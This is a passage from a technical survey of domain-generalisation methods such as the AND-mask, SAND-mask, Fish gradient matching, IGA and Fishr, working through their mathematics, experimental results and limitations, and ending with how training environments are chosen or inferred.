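CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It is not divided into environments, so Parascandolo and colleagues treated each picture as its own environment and applied the mask to batches of 80. If the labels are random, no shared pattern connects pictures to labels, and the gradients from different pictures should mostly disagree.

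An ordinary network memorised the random labels, but raising the threshold even slightly prevented this. With the original labels, a network trained with a low threshold still learned the task and did about as well as the ordinary network on test pictures. At higher thresholds, training accuracy fell, and test accuracy fell more slowly until the two were equal.

In another run, they randomly reassigned 25% of the training labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. The masked network matched the wrong labels less often than chance because it kept predicting the true classes. A fairly weak filter was enough. The best threshold was 0.2, which requires 48 of 80 signs to agree, and a component with random signs would still pass about 9% of the time.

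These results show that the mask resists memorisation, but they do not test the mask under distribution shift, because the training and test pictures come from the same distribution.

### Imitating a player of CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Its levels differ in background and layout but share the same physics and the aim of collecting a coin. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained a strong player on the full range of levels, then used behavioural cloning to train a second network to imitate its choices. They trained the second network on 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels and tested it on one state from each of 2,000 new levels.

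This experiment used a different version of the mask. Common software adds up the gradients of a batch before anyone can inspect their signs, which makes the original version slow in practice. Each step therefore used data from only one level, and the optimiser kept a running average $a$ of each parameter's gradient sign:

$$a \leftarrow \beta a + (1-\beta)\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

Here, $g$ is the current gradient and $\beta$ sets how long past signs affect the average. A parameter changes only when $|a|$ is at least $\tau$. In the five best runs, $\beta$ was between 0.65 and 0.86, so the average covered roughly the last three to seven levels.

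Ordinary Adam and the masked version each got 1,024 trials to find good settings. The ten best masked runs imitated the player more closely on new levels than the ten best ordinary runs. Selecting runs by test loss helped both groups, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, the comparison measured the similarity of the two networks' action probabilities, not success in the game.

Parascandolo and colleagues described the mask as one of several possible ways to improve consistency and called it "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications".

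### Tests on photographs, drawings and linear problems

In *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery*, Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2021) tested a mask that keeps only the gradient components on which all training domains agree. Their rule sums these components across domains instead of averaging them. They used image collections with four domains each, trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, and repeated every experiment 20 times.

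On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average test accuracy was 65.8% with the mask and 63.9% with ordinary training. On Office-Home, which also mixes photographs with artwork, the average was 46.1% with the mask and 44.7% without it. On VLCS, where all four domains consist of photographs, the mask made no difference on average.

As a control on PACS, Mansilla and colleagues applied the same mask to three batches from a single domain, to test whether discarding gradients helps regardless of where they come from. For three of the four test domains, accuracy was lower than with batches from three different domains. Agreement between domains therefore seems to contribute to the gain beyond the effect of smaller updates, though the overall gain is modest.

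Vera and colleagues used the AND-mask to reconstruct medical images from the sound waves that tissue emits after a laser pulse. Their environments differed in equipment properties such as sensor positions. They found that image quality was no worse than with standard training, and in some cases better.

Simple artificial problems show more clearly when the mask fails. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents three linear problems with known invariant features, along with rotated versions of each. The first is a regression on causes and effects, like the three-variable example. With three environments, the AND-mask's mean squared error, averaged over the environments, was about 10.6, compared with 13.4 for ERM and 10.4 for a model trained with the shortcut scrambled. On a linear version of the cow and camel problem, the mask was no better than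 ERM.

The third problem is a linear version of the spirals. Both the AND-mask and IRMv1 came close to the best possible result once there were about six environments. Aubin and colleagues then rotated the inputs so each input coordinate mixed invariant and spurious features. IRMv1 did as well as before, but the AND-mask lost its advantage.

The rotation matters because the mask, like the geometric mean, depends on the choice of coordinates. If two environments have gradients (3, 1) and (1, 2), the signs agree in both components, so the update is the average, (2, 1.5). If the coordinates were instead the sum and difference of the parameters, the gradients would have opposite signs along the difference. The mask would remove that component, and the update in the original coordinates would be (1.75, 1.75). The AND-mask therefore works best when individual parameters correspond to separate patterns.

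Some of the poor results on such problems may be due to tuning. In *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo found that established algorithms could solve one of the original problems with better settings. They then made the problems harder, and the AND-mask did best among the methods they tried. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the AND-mask.

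### Dead zones

*SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2021) identified a side effect of the AND-mask that it calls dead zones, which are regions of parameter space where the environments disagree and the mask blocks the update. If no component passes, the masked gradient is zero and plain gradient descent stops.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ in one environment and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$ in the other. The two gradients have opposite signs everywhere between 1 and 3, so the whole interval is a dead zone. Masked gradient descent stops just above 1 if it starts at 0, and just below 3 if it starts at 5. Ordinary training would reach 2 from either starting point.

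If all signs are random, requiring full agreement blocks a given component with probability $(2^d-2)/2^d$, or 7/8 for four environments. The components of a large network are much less likely to all be blocked at once. Shahtalebi and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but their experiments on the spirals suggest that dead zones still cause trouble. The AND-mask failed when they turned off momentum. Momentum lets an optimiser continue in the direction of earlier gradients, so it can keep moving through a dead zone.

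The results also depended strongly on the network's initial parameters, as in the one-parameter example, and noise in the spiral inputs reduced accuracy. Because the mask counts tiny and large gradients equally, a small disturbance that flips one sign can block an update on which all the other environments agree.

Mansilla and colleagues tried to avoid dead zones by giving blocked parameters small random updates. This averaged 65.3% on PACS, slightly below the 65.8% from setting those updates to zero. Dead zones may therefore have mattered less on PACS than on the spirals, although Mansilla and colleagues also used Adam, which includes momentum.

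### A smoother threshold: the SAND-mask

The SAND-mask of Shahtalebi and colleagues replaces the choice between 0 and 1 with a weight that also depends on whether the gradients have similar sizes:

$$m_j = \max\left(0, \tanh\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\left|\frac{1}{d}\sum_e \operatorname{sign}([\nabla R^e]_j)\right| - \tau\right)\right)\right), \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the gradients}}{(\text{average gradient})^2}$$

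The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, gradients of 1 and 3 receive a weight of 0.96, while gradients of 0.1 and 3.9 receive 0.50. The AND-mask gives both pairs a weight of 1.

The SAND-mask still gives zero weight to any component whose agreement is below the threshold, so it reduces dead zones only if the user lowers $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ does not help with two environments, because opposite signs add up to zero and the formula then gives zero for every $\tau$ from 0 to 1. The interval between 1 and 3 therefore remains a dead zone. The user also cannot require full agreement, because at $\tau = 1$ the weight is zero even when every sign matches.

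Shahtalebi and colleagues compared the masks on the spirals with 16 environments. They chose the settings either by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments or by accuracy on the test environment:

| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.8% | 94.2% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 89.0% |
| AND-mask | 88.0% | 97.3% |
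| SAND-mask | 49.2% | 91.1% |

The AND-mask remained far ahead when no test data influenced the settings, which strengthens the original result. However, the right-hand column qualifies that result by showing that some ERM runs did learn the spirals with only 16 environments, though these runs could not be identified from their accuracy on the training environments. The SAND-mask lost almost all of the AND-mask's advantage on the problem that had motivated it.

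Shahtalebi and colleagues mention another limitation of both masks. A penalty such as IRM's changes which solution minimises the objective, but a mask only filters the gradient updates. If a network has learned the invariant pattern and some training loss remains, the gradients of the pooled loss still favour shortcuts, and any shortcut components that pass the mask can undo the earlier progress.

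### Invariant Gradient Alignment for language models

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (June 2026) adapts gradient masking to distillation, in which a small "student" language model learns from the worked solutions of a larger "teacher". Its method shares the abbreviation IGA with an older one, inter-environmental gradient alignment, from *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020).

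Most reasoning datasets do not come with suitable environments, so the researchers created them. The teacher model, GPT-4.5, extracted the logical structure of each problem and wrote matching versions in mathematics, medicine, law and science. After quality checks, this gave 39,000 sets of four problems with worked solutions. Each subject is one environment. The logic is the same in all four, so differences between their gradients should mostly reflect subject matter.

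The student was LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction $AB$, the product of two much thinner matrices. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each of the four versions and convert it into a gradient for the full weight matrix.
2. For every entry of the matrix, compute the average $\bar{g}$ and the variance $V$ of the four gradients.
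3. Multiply $\bar{g}$ by the mask $\exp(-\tau V)$, with $\tau = 0.5$.
4. Find the closest matrix of rank 16 to the result, split it into two thin factors, and use these to update $A$ and $B$.

The main test was a set of graduate-level problems called ARB. The student reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the gains on three other tests were 11.8 to 13.6 percentage points. An epoch took 4.6 hours, about twice the 2.1 hours of standard LoRA training. Most of the extra time went to processing four versions of each problem.

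The mask accounts for less than a third of the gain. Training on the matched problems with a plain average of the gradients gave 75.1% accuracy, and a binary AND-mask gave 77.3%. Applying the smooth mask to groups of unrelated problems gave 73.6%, lower than matched problems with no mask. Agreement between gradients appears to be informative only if the environments share a pattern.

The baseline is also puzzling. According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning used the same matched problems without grouping them. This should be almost the same as averaging the four gradients, yet the two results differ by 10 points. The test subjects also weren't entirely new, since law and biology were excluded from the ARB training questions but included in the matched problems.

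### Does a large $\tau$ recover the AND-mask?

As $\tau$ grows, the smooth mask keeps only components with exactly equal gradients, so it does not approach the AND-mask as the paper claims. For example, gradients of 1 and 3 agree in sign, so the AND-mask keeps their average of 2 unchanged. Their variance is 1, so the smooth mask multiplies the average by $\exp(-\tau)$, which is 0.61 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.14 at $\tau = 2$ and nearly zero at $\tau = 10$.

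Small gradients produce the opposite error. Gradients of 0.03 and −0.01 have opposite signs, so an AND-mask requiring full agreement removes them. Their variance is only 0.0004, so the smooth mask keeps 99.6% of their average even at $\tau = 10$.

This dependence on scale makes it unclear how the mask could have worked at the stated setting. The adapted matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. If each of the four gradients for such a matrix has norm 1, the average variance per entry is at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and with $\tau = 0.5$ a typical entry would hardly change. An effect of four percentage points would require far larger gradients or a rescaling step that the paper does not describe.

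The smooth mask avoids dead zones because it never reaches zero. In the one-parameter example, the variance of the two gradients is 1 everywhere, so the mask multiplies the ordinary update by $\exp(-\tau)$. Gradient descent therefore reaches the same compromise of 2 as ERM, but more slowly. Adam's rescaling would remove most of the slowdown.

The conversion back to low-rank adapters has a separate problem, because the two factors from step 4 multiply to give the masked gradient but are not necessarily the gradients of $A$ and $B$. If $A$ and $B$ are both the number 1 and the masked gradient is 4, the factors could be 2 and 2 or −2 and −2. Subtracting a small multiple of the first pair from $A$ and $B$ lowers $AB$, as it should, but subtracting the same multiple of the second pair raises it. The published procedure does not specify which pair to use, so the description alone is not enough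 to reproduce the reported results.

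## Matching gradients across data sources

The masks discard gradient components that are inconsistent across environments, but they do not make the gradients more similar. Gradient matching changes the objective to favour parameters at which the environments' gradients are similar, so that a step that helps one environment also helps the others.

### What the inner product measures

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the risks $R_1$ and $R_2$ in two environments, at the same parameters $\theta$. To get their inner product, $g_1 \cdot g_2$, multiply matching components and add up the results. After a small step with learning rate $\alpha$ on environment 1 alone, the risk in environment 2 is

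$$R_2(\theta - \alpha g_1) \approx R_2(\theta) - \alpha \, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

If the inner product of the two environments' gradients is positive, a small gradient step on environment 1 also lowers the risk in environment 2. The inner product is symmetric, so a step of the same size on environment 2 lowers the risk in environment 1 by about the same amount. For example, gradients of (3, 1) and (1, 2) have an inner product of 5, so a step with $\alpha = 0.01$ on one environment lowers the other's risk by about 0.05. If the second gradient is (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the step raises the other's risk by about 0.01. These estimates ignore curvature, so they hold only for small steps.

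Unlike the AND-mask, the inner product depends on the size of each gradient component and does not change when the coordinates are rotated. It can also be positive when the gradients disagree about some parameters, if their agreement about others outweighs the disagreement.

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, subtract the average inner product from the ordinary loss. With $S$ environments, their objective is

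$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} R_i(\theta) - \gamma \, \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much agreement counts. *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (2025) adopts the same criterion for data that stay on separate machines.

A hundred environments form 4,950 pairs, but there is no need to compute each inner product, because

$$\sum_{i<j} g_i \cdot g_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i \|g_i\|^2\right)$$

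The right-hand side needs only 101 squared lengths, so the cost grows linearly with the number of environments.

The objective contains gradients, so minimising it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in a large network. The objective can also fall simply because the gradients grow. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the losses are $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$. Their average is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2 + \frac{1}{2}$, and the inner product of their gradients is $(\theta-2)^2 - 1$. If $\gamma$ is above ½, the objective falls without limit as $\theta$ moves away from 2. For this reason, Shi and colleagues divided the inner product by the lengths of the gradients when they optimised the objective directly.

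### Fish step by step

To avoid second derivatives, Shi and colleagues designed an algorithm called Fish, which uses only ordinary gradients. One round works as follows:

1. Make a copy $\tilde\theta$ of the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Put the environments in random order.
3. For each environment in turn, draw a batch of its data, compute the gradient $\tilde g$ at the copy's current position, and update the copy: $\tilde\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \alpha\tilde g$.
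4. Move the original parameters part of the way towards the copy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$.

Nothing in these steps mentions an inner product. It arises because the copy has already moved by the time Fish computes the second gradient.

The analysis comes from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018). The paper introduced Reptile, an algorithm that searches for initial parameters that let a model learn a new task from a few examples. Reptile takes several steps on one task, then moves the initial parameters towards the result. Fish has the same structure but takes each step on a different environment.

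Suppose there are two environments with Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$, and Fish visits environment 1 first. The first step moves the copy by $-\alpha g_1$. At the new position, the gradient of environment 2 is

$$\tilde g_2 = g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^2)$$

because the Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. After both steps, the distance from the copy to the original is

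$$\theta - \tilde\theta = \alpha g_1 + \alpha\tilde g_2 = \alpha(g_1 + g_2) - \alpha^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^3)$$

In the opposite order, the second term is $\alpha^2 H_1 g_2$. Both orders are equally likely, so the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta - \tilde\theta] = \alpha(g_1 + g_2) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2\right) + O(\alpha^3)$$

By the product rule, the expression in the second pair of brackets is the gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$. This gives

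$$\mathbb{E}[\theta - \tilde\theta] = \alpha(g_1 + g_2) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2) + O(\alpha^3)$$

Fish moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction to this expression. The first term therefore lowers the average loss, as in ERM, and the second raises the inner product. With more environments, the second term contains the sum of $\nabla(g_i \cdot g_j)$ over all pairs. (The derivation by Shi and colleagues has a wrong sign in one line and a different constant for more than two environments, but neither affects their theorem, which concerns only the direction of the extra term.)

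### How strong is the extra term?

Comparing the two terms shows that Fish corresponds to $\gamma = \alpha(S-1)/4$ in the original objective. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$ for a tumour-detection dataset with three training hospitals, so $\gamma$ was 0.0005. A larger $\alpha$ or more steps would strengthen the extra term. But the expansion holds only when $\alpha$ times the number of steps is small, as Nichol and colleagues point out, so the term is weak whenever the approximation is accurate.

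When $\epsilon = 1$, $\theta$ moves all the way to the copy, and Fish becomes ordinary training in which every batch comes from a single environment. A smaller $\epsilon$ allows a larger $\alpha$ for the same overall progress, and so gives more weight to agreement. But accuracy changed little when Shi and colleagues varied $\alpha$ while keeping $\alpha\epsilon$ constant.

They also designed SmoothFish, which restores direct control over the inner-product term. It also computes the ordinary gradients at the starting point, subtracts their contribution from Fish's update, and multiplies the remainder by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 gives ERM and a factor of 1 gives Fish. On six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real distribution shifts, they found that the factor made little difference. This makes tuning easier, but it leaves it unclear how much the inner-product term contributed to Fish's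 results there.

In the one-parameter example, Fish has no dead zone. Its expected step is proportional to $\theta - 2$, so it converges to 2, the same compromise as ERM. The gradients there are 1 and −1, and their inner product is at its minimum. The extra term is too weak to overcome the average loss and only slows convergence slightly.

### The four-feature example

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of matching with a two-class problem that has four binary features. The last three columns show the values of the features:

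| Share of examples | Label | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 30% of cases, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

A model that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is 1 gets all of the first two rows and 30% of the last row right. Its accuracy is 50 + 40 + 3 = 93% in every environment.

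The shortcut predicts 1 whenever the second or third feature is 1. In training, it also gets the first two rows right, along with 70% of the last row, for an accuracy of 50 + 40 + 7 = 97%. In the test environment, it gets the whole second row wrong, so its accuracy is 50 + 7 = 57%.

The shortcut is a patchwork solution because the second feature is useful only in environment 1 and the third only in environment 2. In a linear model, if a feature is always 0 in an environment, the gradient for its weight is also 0 there. The weights on the second and third features therefore add nothing to the inner product, while the weight on the first feature can add to it.

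ERM reached 97% accuracy in training and 57% on the test data, while Fish and direct optimisation each reached 93% on both. ERM gave weights of 2.8 to the invariant feature and 3.3 to each shortcut feature, whereas Fish gave weights of 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. Fish therefore relied less on the shortcut features but still used them.

The margin is small, though. With the published weights and intercept, an input of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives an output of 0.0 for Fish and 0.1 for ERM, to one decimal place. The predicted class should change at about zero, and half of the test examples produce this output, so a small change in training could alter the result considerably.

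### Coloured shapes and random grouping

Shi and colleagues provided stronger evidence from a larger experiment, in which they trained a network to distinguish squares from ovals in simple images. In each training environment, all squares had one colour and all ovals another, and no two environments shared a colour. In the test data, colours were assigned at random, so only shape was useful.

All methods reached 100% training accuracy for any number of environments from 5 to 50. In testing, Fish exceeded 90% with 10 environments and came close to 100% with 20, while ERM was still close to chance with 20 and reached 95% only with 40 or more. A network can memorise a few pairs of colours, but this becomes harder as the number of environments grows, which probably explains why ERM eventually learned the shapes. Optimising the inner product directly worked about as well as Fish but took roughly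 ten times as long.

To find out whether the division into environments mattered, the researchers ran Fish on batches that mixed examples from all of them. With ten environments, test accuracy dropped from 100% to 50%, the same as ERM. For two environments, the reason is easy to see. Each mixed batch has an average gradient of $(g_1+g_2)/2$, so the inner product between two such batches is on average

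$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2 + 2\,g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

This can increase because the individual gradients get longer, without more agreement between them. Reptile failed similarly. It takes all the steps of a round on one environment, which rewards agreement within that environment, and its test accuracy stayed at 50%.

The ablation was much less clear on real images. Random grouping scored about one to two percentage points below Fish on three datasets and matched it on a fourth. The clear result on coloured shapes therefore shows how well Fish can work when the environments isolate the shortcut perfectly, as the Colored MNIST results showed for IRM.

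Studies also disagree on whether Fish reliably aligns gradients. Shi and colleagues found that the normalised inner product rose during training on coloured shapes under Fish but not under ERM. However, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that the angles between Fish's gradient and those of the individual environments fluctuated considerably on coloured digits and PACS. The environments' gradients were less correlated than under ERM, and Fish did not significantly improve accuracy.

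### Penalising differences between mean gradients

Here, IGA means inter-environment gradient alignment, an older method that penalises the variance of the environments' gradients. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, start from a model that adapts to each environment by taking one gradient step on it. If all environments call for the same step, the adapted models make the same predictions. Their objective is

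$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_i R_i(\theta - \alpha \bar g) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{S}\sum_i \|g_i - \bar g\|^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. The first term measures the loss after one step along this average, and the second is the variance of the gradients, added up over all parameters.

With two environments, the variance equals

$$\frac{1}{4}\|g_1 - g_2\|^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2 - 2\,g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

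Reducing the penalty therefore favours gradients that have a high inner product but are also short, so this objective cannot fall without limit, unlike the unnormalised inner-product objective. In the one-parameter example, the gradients differ by 2 at every value of $\theta$, so the penalty is constant and does not affect the solution.

Koyama and Yamaguchi apply the method to the regression from the first section, in which $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ equals $\beta Y$ plus noise. The variance of the gradients is zero only for the predictor $2X_1$, where the gradient is (2, 0) in every environment. A further gradient step with $\alpha = 0.5$ turns this into the correct predictor, $X_1$. This step is necessary because the variance is not zero at $X_1$ itself. If $\beta$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the gradients at $X_1$ are (0, −20) and (0, −40), and their variance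 is 100.

On Colored MNIST, IGA's accuracy in the worst environment was 62.0%, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. The researchers also designed a harder version in which some images contain blue. The final label usually agrees with the digit's shape in images without blue and usually contradicts it in images with blue. A model needs both shape and blue to reach the best possible accuracy of 75%, and shape alone can give as little as 25%. IGA reached 59.4% and IRM 43.0%, and IGA's result shows that it was using the blue channel. Methods that match feature distributions would tend to discard this channel, because the share of blue images differs between environments.

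IGA did less well on the linear problems of Aubin and colleagues. On the linear version of the spirals with five environments, its error rate was 0.36, about the same as ERM's 0.37, while the AND-mask's was 0.01. Rotating the inputs, which removes the AND-mask's advantage, barely changed the error rates of IGA and ERM.

The main practical obstacle is noise in small batches, which inflates this penalty as it would the IRMv1 penalty. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good model without using the full training data at every step, which kept them from applying IGA to larger image collections. The inner product does not have this bias, because it multiplies gradients from separate batches.

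### Fishr: matching the variance within each environment

*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that methods comparing mean gradients lose their effect as training converges, because the gradients approach zero even if the environments still differ in curvature.

Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, therefore compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary. Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient for example $i$ in environment $e$, and $g_e$ the average over the $n_e$ examples in that environment. Fishr computes a variance for every parameter:

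$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e - 1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} (g_e^i - g_e)^2$$

where the square applies to each component separately. It then adds a penalty on the differences between environments to the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{S}\sum_e \|v_e - \bar v\|^2$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_e$.

The link to curvature relies on three approximations. The first replaces the Hessian of a classifier's loss with its Fisher information, which averages the squared gradients over labels drawn from the model's predictions. The second replaces these labels with the real ones. The third subtracts the mean gradient, which makes no difference when the mean is zero. Under these approximations, the variances $v_e$ match the diagonal of the Hessian, so equal variances imply similar curvature. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the second approximation is valid only under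 strong assumptions, in particular that the model's predictions converge to the true label probabilities.

As evidence, the Fishr paper reports a cosine similarity above 0.996 between the gradient variances and the Hessian's diagonal in both environments, for a network trained by ERM on Colored MNIST. This measure ignores differences in size, which can affect whether Fishr penalises a model. For example, suppose a model predicts labels from colour alone with 85% confidence, and a single weight controls that confidence. The curvature with respect to this weight is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, in both training environments. The gradient variance is 0.09 where colour matches 90% of the labels and 0.16 where it matches 80%. Fishr penalises this shortcut because the error rates differ between the environments, even though the curvature is the same.

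V-REx responds to the same difference because Fishr is in effect a more detailed version of it. Ramé and colleagues show that for the intercept of a two-class classifier, the average squared gradient is exactly the mean squared error of the predictions. For any other weight in the last layer, it is the mean squared error with each example weighted by the square of the corresponding feature. If a feature is either present or absent, Fishr therefore compares the environments' errors on examples that have it.

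Fishr therefore also has V-REx's weakness when some environments are noisier than others. If a single weight multiplies the chosen feature in the three-variable regression with noise variances of 10 and 20, the Fishr penalty is 360,000 for the invariant predictor $X_1$ and only 1,600 for the shortcut $X_2$.

On Colored MNIST, where the noise is the same in all environments, Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy with settings tuned for IRM, compared with 65.6% for IRM. Restricting the penalty to the last layer gave 69.5%. With this restriction, Fishr added only 2.7% to the training time on PACS. Ramé and colleagues estimate that Fish's training time is that of ERM multiplied by the number of environments.

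With small batches, Fishr relies on a running average of the variances. In DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, accuracy on the environment with reversed colours was 34.0% without this average and 58.9% with it. Penalising mean gradients instead gave 50.0% with the same refinements, and combining both penalties gave 66.3%. The researchers chose the settings for these results using the test environment. When they used only the training environments, every version had an accuracy of about 10%.

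A more direct alternative is to match the Hessians themselves. *Moment Alignment* (2025) combines Hessian and gradient matching in one theory, and reduces computation by calculating exact Hessians only for the last layer.

### Agreement on a shortcut

In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that a model's gradients are equal across environments if the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment and the model ignores all spurious features, and would still ignore them after any small change to its parameters. They conclude that matching gradients should encourage invariance. However, equal gradients do not prove that a model uses invariant features, because a watermark that marks the same class in all training environments would also produce them.

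The condition about small changes is hard to satisfy, since a slight change to one weight can bring a shortcut back. In the regression with $\beta$ equal to 10 and 20, the predictor $X_1$ does not use the shortcut $X_2$, but its gradients are (0, −20) and (0, −40), so gradient descent would give $X_2$ a positive weight in either environment. The inner product of the gradients is 800, so a small step towards the shortcut on one environment also reduces the loss on the other. The AND-mask would also allow this update. $X_2$ is useful in both environments, and only the size of its best weight differs.

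Like IRMv1, these methods stop working once a network memorises its training data. When the network fits every training example perfectly, the penalties of IGA and Fishr are zero and Fish no longer updates the parameters. Shi and colleagues argue that their objective, unlike IGA, avoids this problem because it can favour solutions other than ERM's. But the gradient of the inner product, $H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1$, is also zero at such a point, so training does not move the parameters away from it.

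Gradient matching therefore has to start before the network comes to rely on a shortcut. This fits the coloured-shapes experiment, in which ERM and Fish both reached perfect training accuracy but learned different features. It also fits the WILDS result for tumour detection, where Fish did best when started from a network that ERM had trained on only 10% of the data. On satellite images and camera-trap pictures, however, Fish did best when started from a fully trained network, so early intervention is not always better.

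### Hundreds of environments

Fish did not improve on ERM by the main measures for the two WILDS datasets with the most environments. One contains pictures from 324 camera traps, and the other contains product reviews by 7,676 customers. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of environments and describe it as a common drawback of domain generalisation methods.

Fish samples a few environments per round because it cannot visit thousands. With 5 of the 5,008 training reviewers sampled per round, any particular pair of reviewers appears together about once in 1.25 million rounds. For the camera traps, with 10 of 245 training locations sampled per round, a given pair appears about once in 660 rounds. The sampled pairs still give the right inner product on average, but the estimate is noisy. Longer rounds may not solve this, since doubling the number of environments per round from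 10 to 20 slightly reduced accuracy on two other datasets, and more steps also make the expansion behind Fish less accurate.

Gradient matching may also help less when there are many environments. On the coloured shapes, ERM learned the right feature on its own once there were 40 environments, because the shortcut had become harder to learn than the shape. The experiments on camera traps and reviews do not distinguish this explanation from the effect of noisy sampling.

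## Choosing, counting and inferring environments

Every method described so far needs data already divided into environments. The division determines which patterns look invariant, so a poor division can lead a method to keep a shortcut or discard a useful feature.

### What makes a division useful

In a useful division of the data into environments, each spurious feature's relation to the label differs between environments, while the invariant features' relation to the label stays the same.

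Colored MNIST meets both conditions, since colour matches the label in 80% of the images from one training source and 90% from the other, while shape matches it in 75% from both. Suppose someone pools equal numbers of images from the two sources without recording where each came from, then splits them by odd and even file numbers. Colour then matches the label in 85% of the images in both halves, and shape in 75%. A model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, so IRMv1 learns the same shortcut as ERM. Fish lost its advantage on coloured shapes for a similar reason when its batches mixed all the environments.

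A partly informative division is only slightly better. If one half takes 60% of its images from the first source and the other half takes 40%, colour matches the label in 84% of cases in one half and 86% in the other. This difference is a fifth of what it was, so the penalty on the colour-only model falls to a twenty-fifth. The penalty weight $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 460, instead of 19, for the shape-only model to have the lower objective.

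Dividing the images by their label causes the opposite problem. All images in one environment then have label 1 and all those in the other have label 0, so no feature predicts the same average label in both. The penalty would discourage the model from using shape as well as colour.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, states these conditions exactly for causal variables. If the environments never change how the label arises from its direct causes, any set of inputs that contains all of these causes and no direct or indirect effect of the label is invariant. For these to be the only invariant sets, the environments must break the invariance of every set that includes an effect or omits a cause. The direct causes are then the smallest invariant set, but not the only one, because adding an irrelevant variable preserves invariance.

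One requirement can fail while the other holds. When only $\beta$ varies in the regression from the first section, the environments show that the effect $X_2$ is not an invariant predictor, but the empty set still passes the invariance test. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also rules out the case in which spurious inputs exactly compensate for an omitted invariant one.

Patel's result also requires the environments' inputs to overlap, because labels for the same input can be compared across environments only if that input occurs in more than one. Large differences between environments make shortcuts easier to expose but leave less overlap. In simulations with strong shifts, two natural tests of invariance wrongly rejected the true causes in 49% and 100% of trials, instead of the intended 5%, because they did not separate differences in the inputs from differences in how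 the inputs relate to the label.

### Inferring environments from a model's errors

If nobody recorded the sources, one option is to infer a division from the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced a method for this, abbreviated EIIL:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Keep this model fixed and find the split into two environments that most violates invariance.
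3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM, GroupDRO or a similar method.

In the second step, each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The risk of the reference model $\tilde\Phi$ in that environment is a weighted sum:

$$\tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

The search adjusts the probabilities to make the gradient with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$ as large as possible. This is the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty, which training normally makes small.

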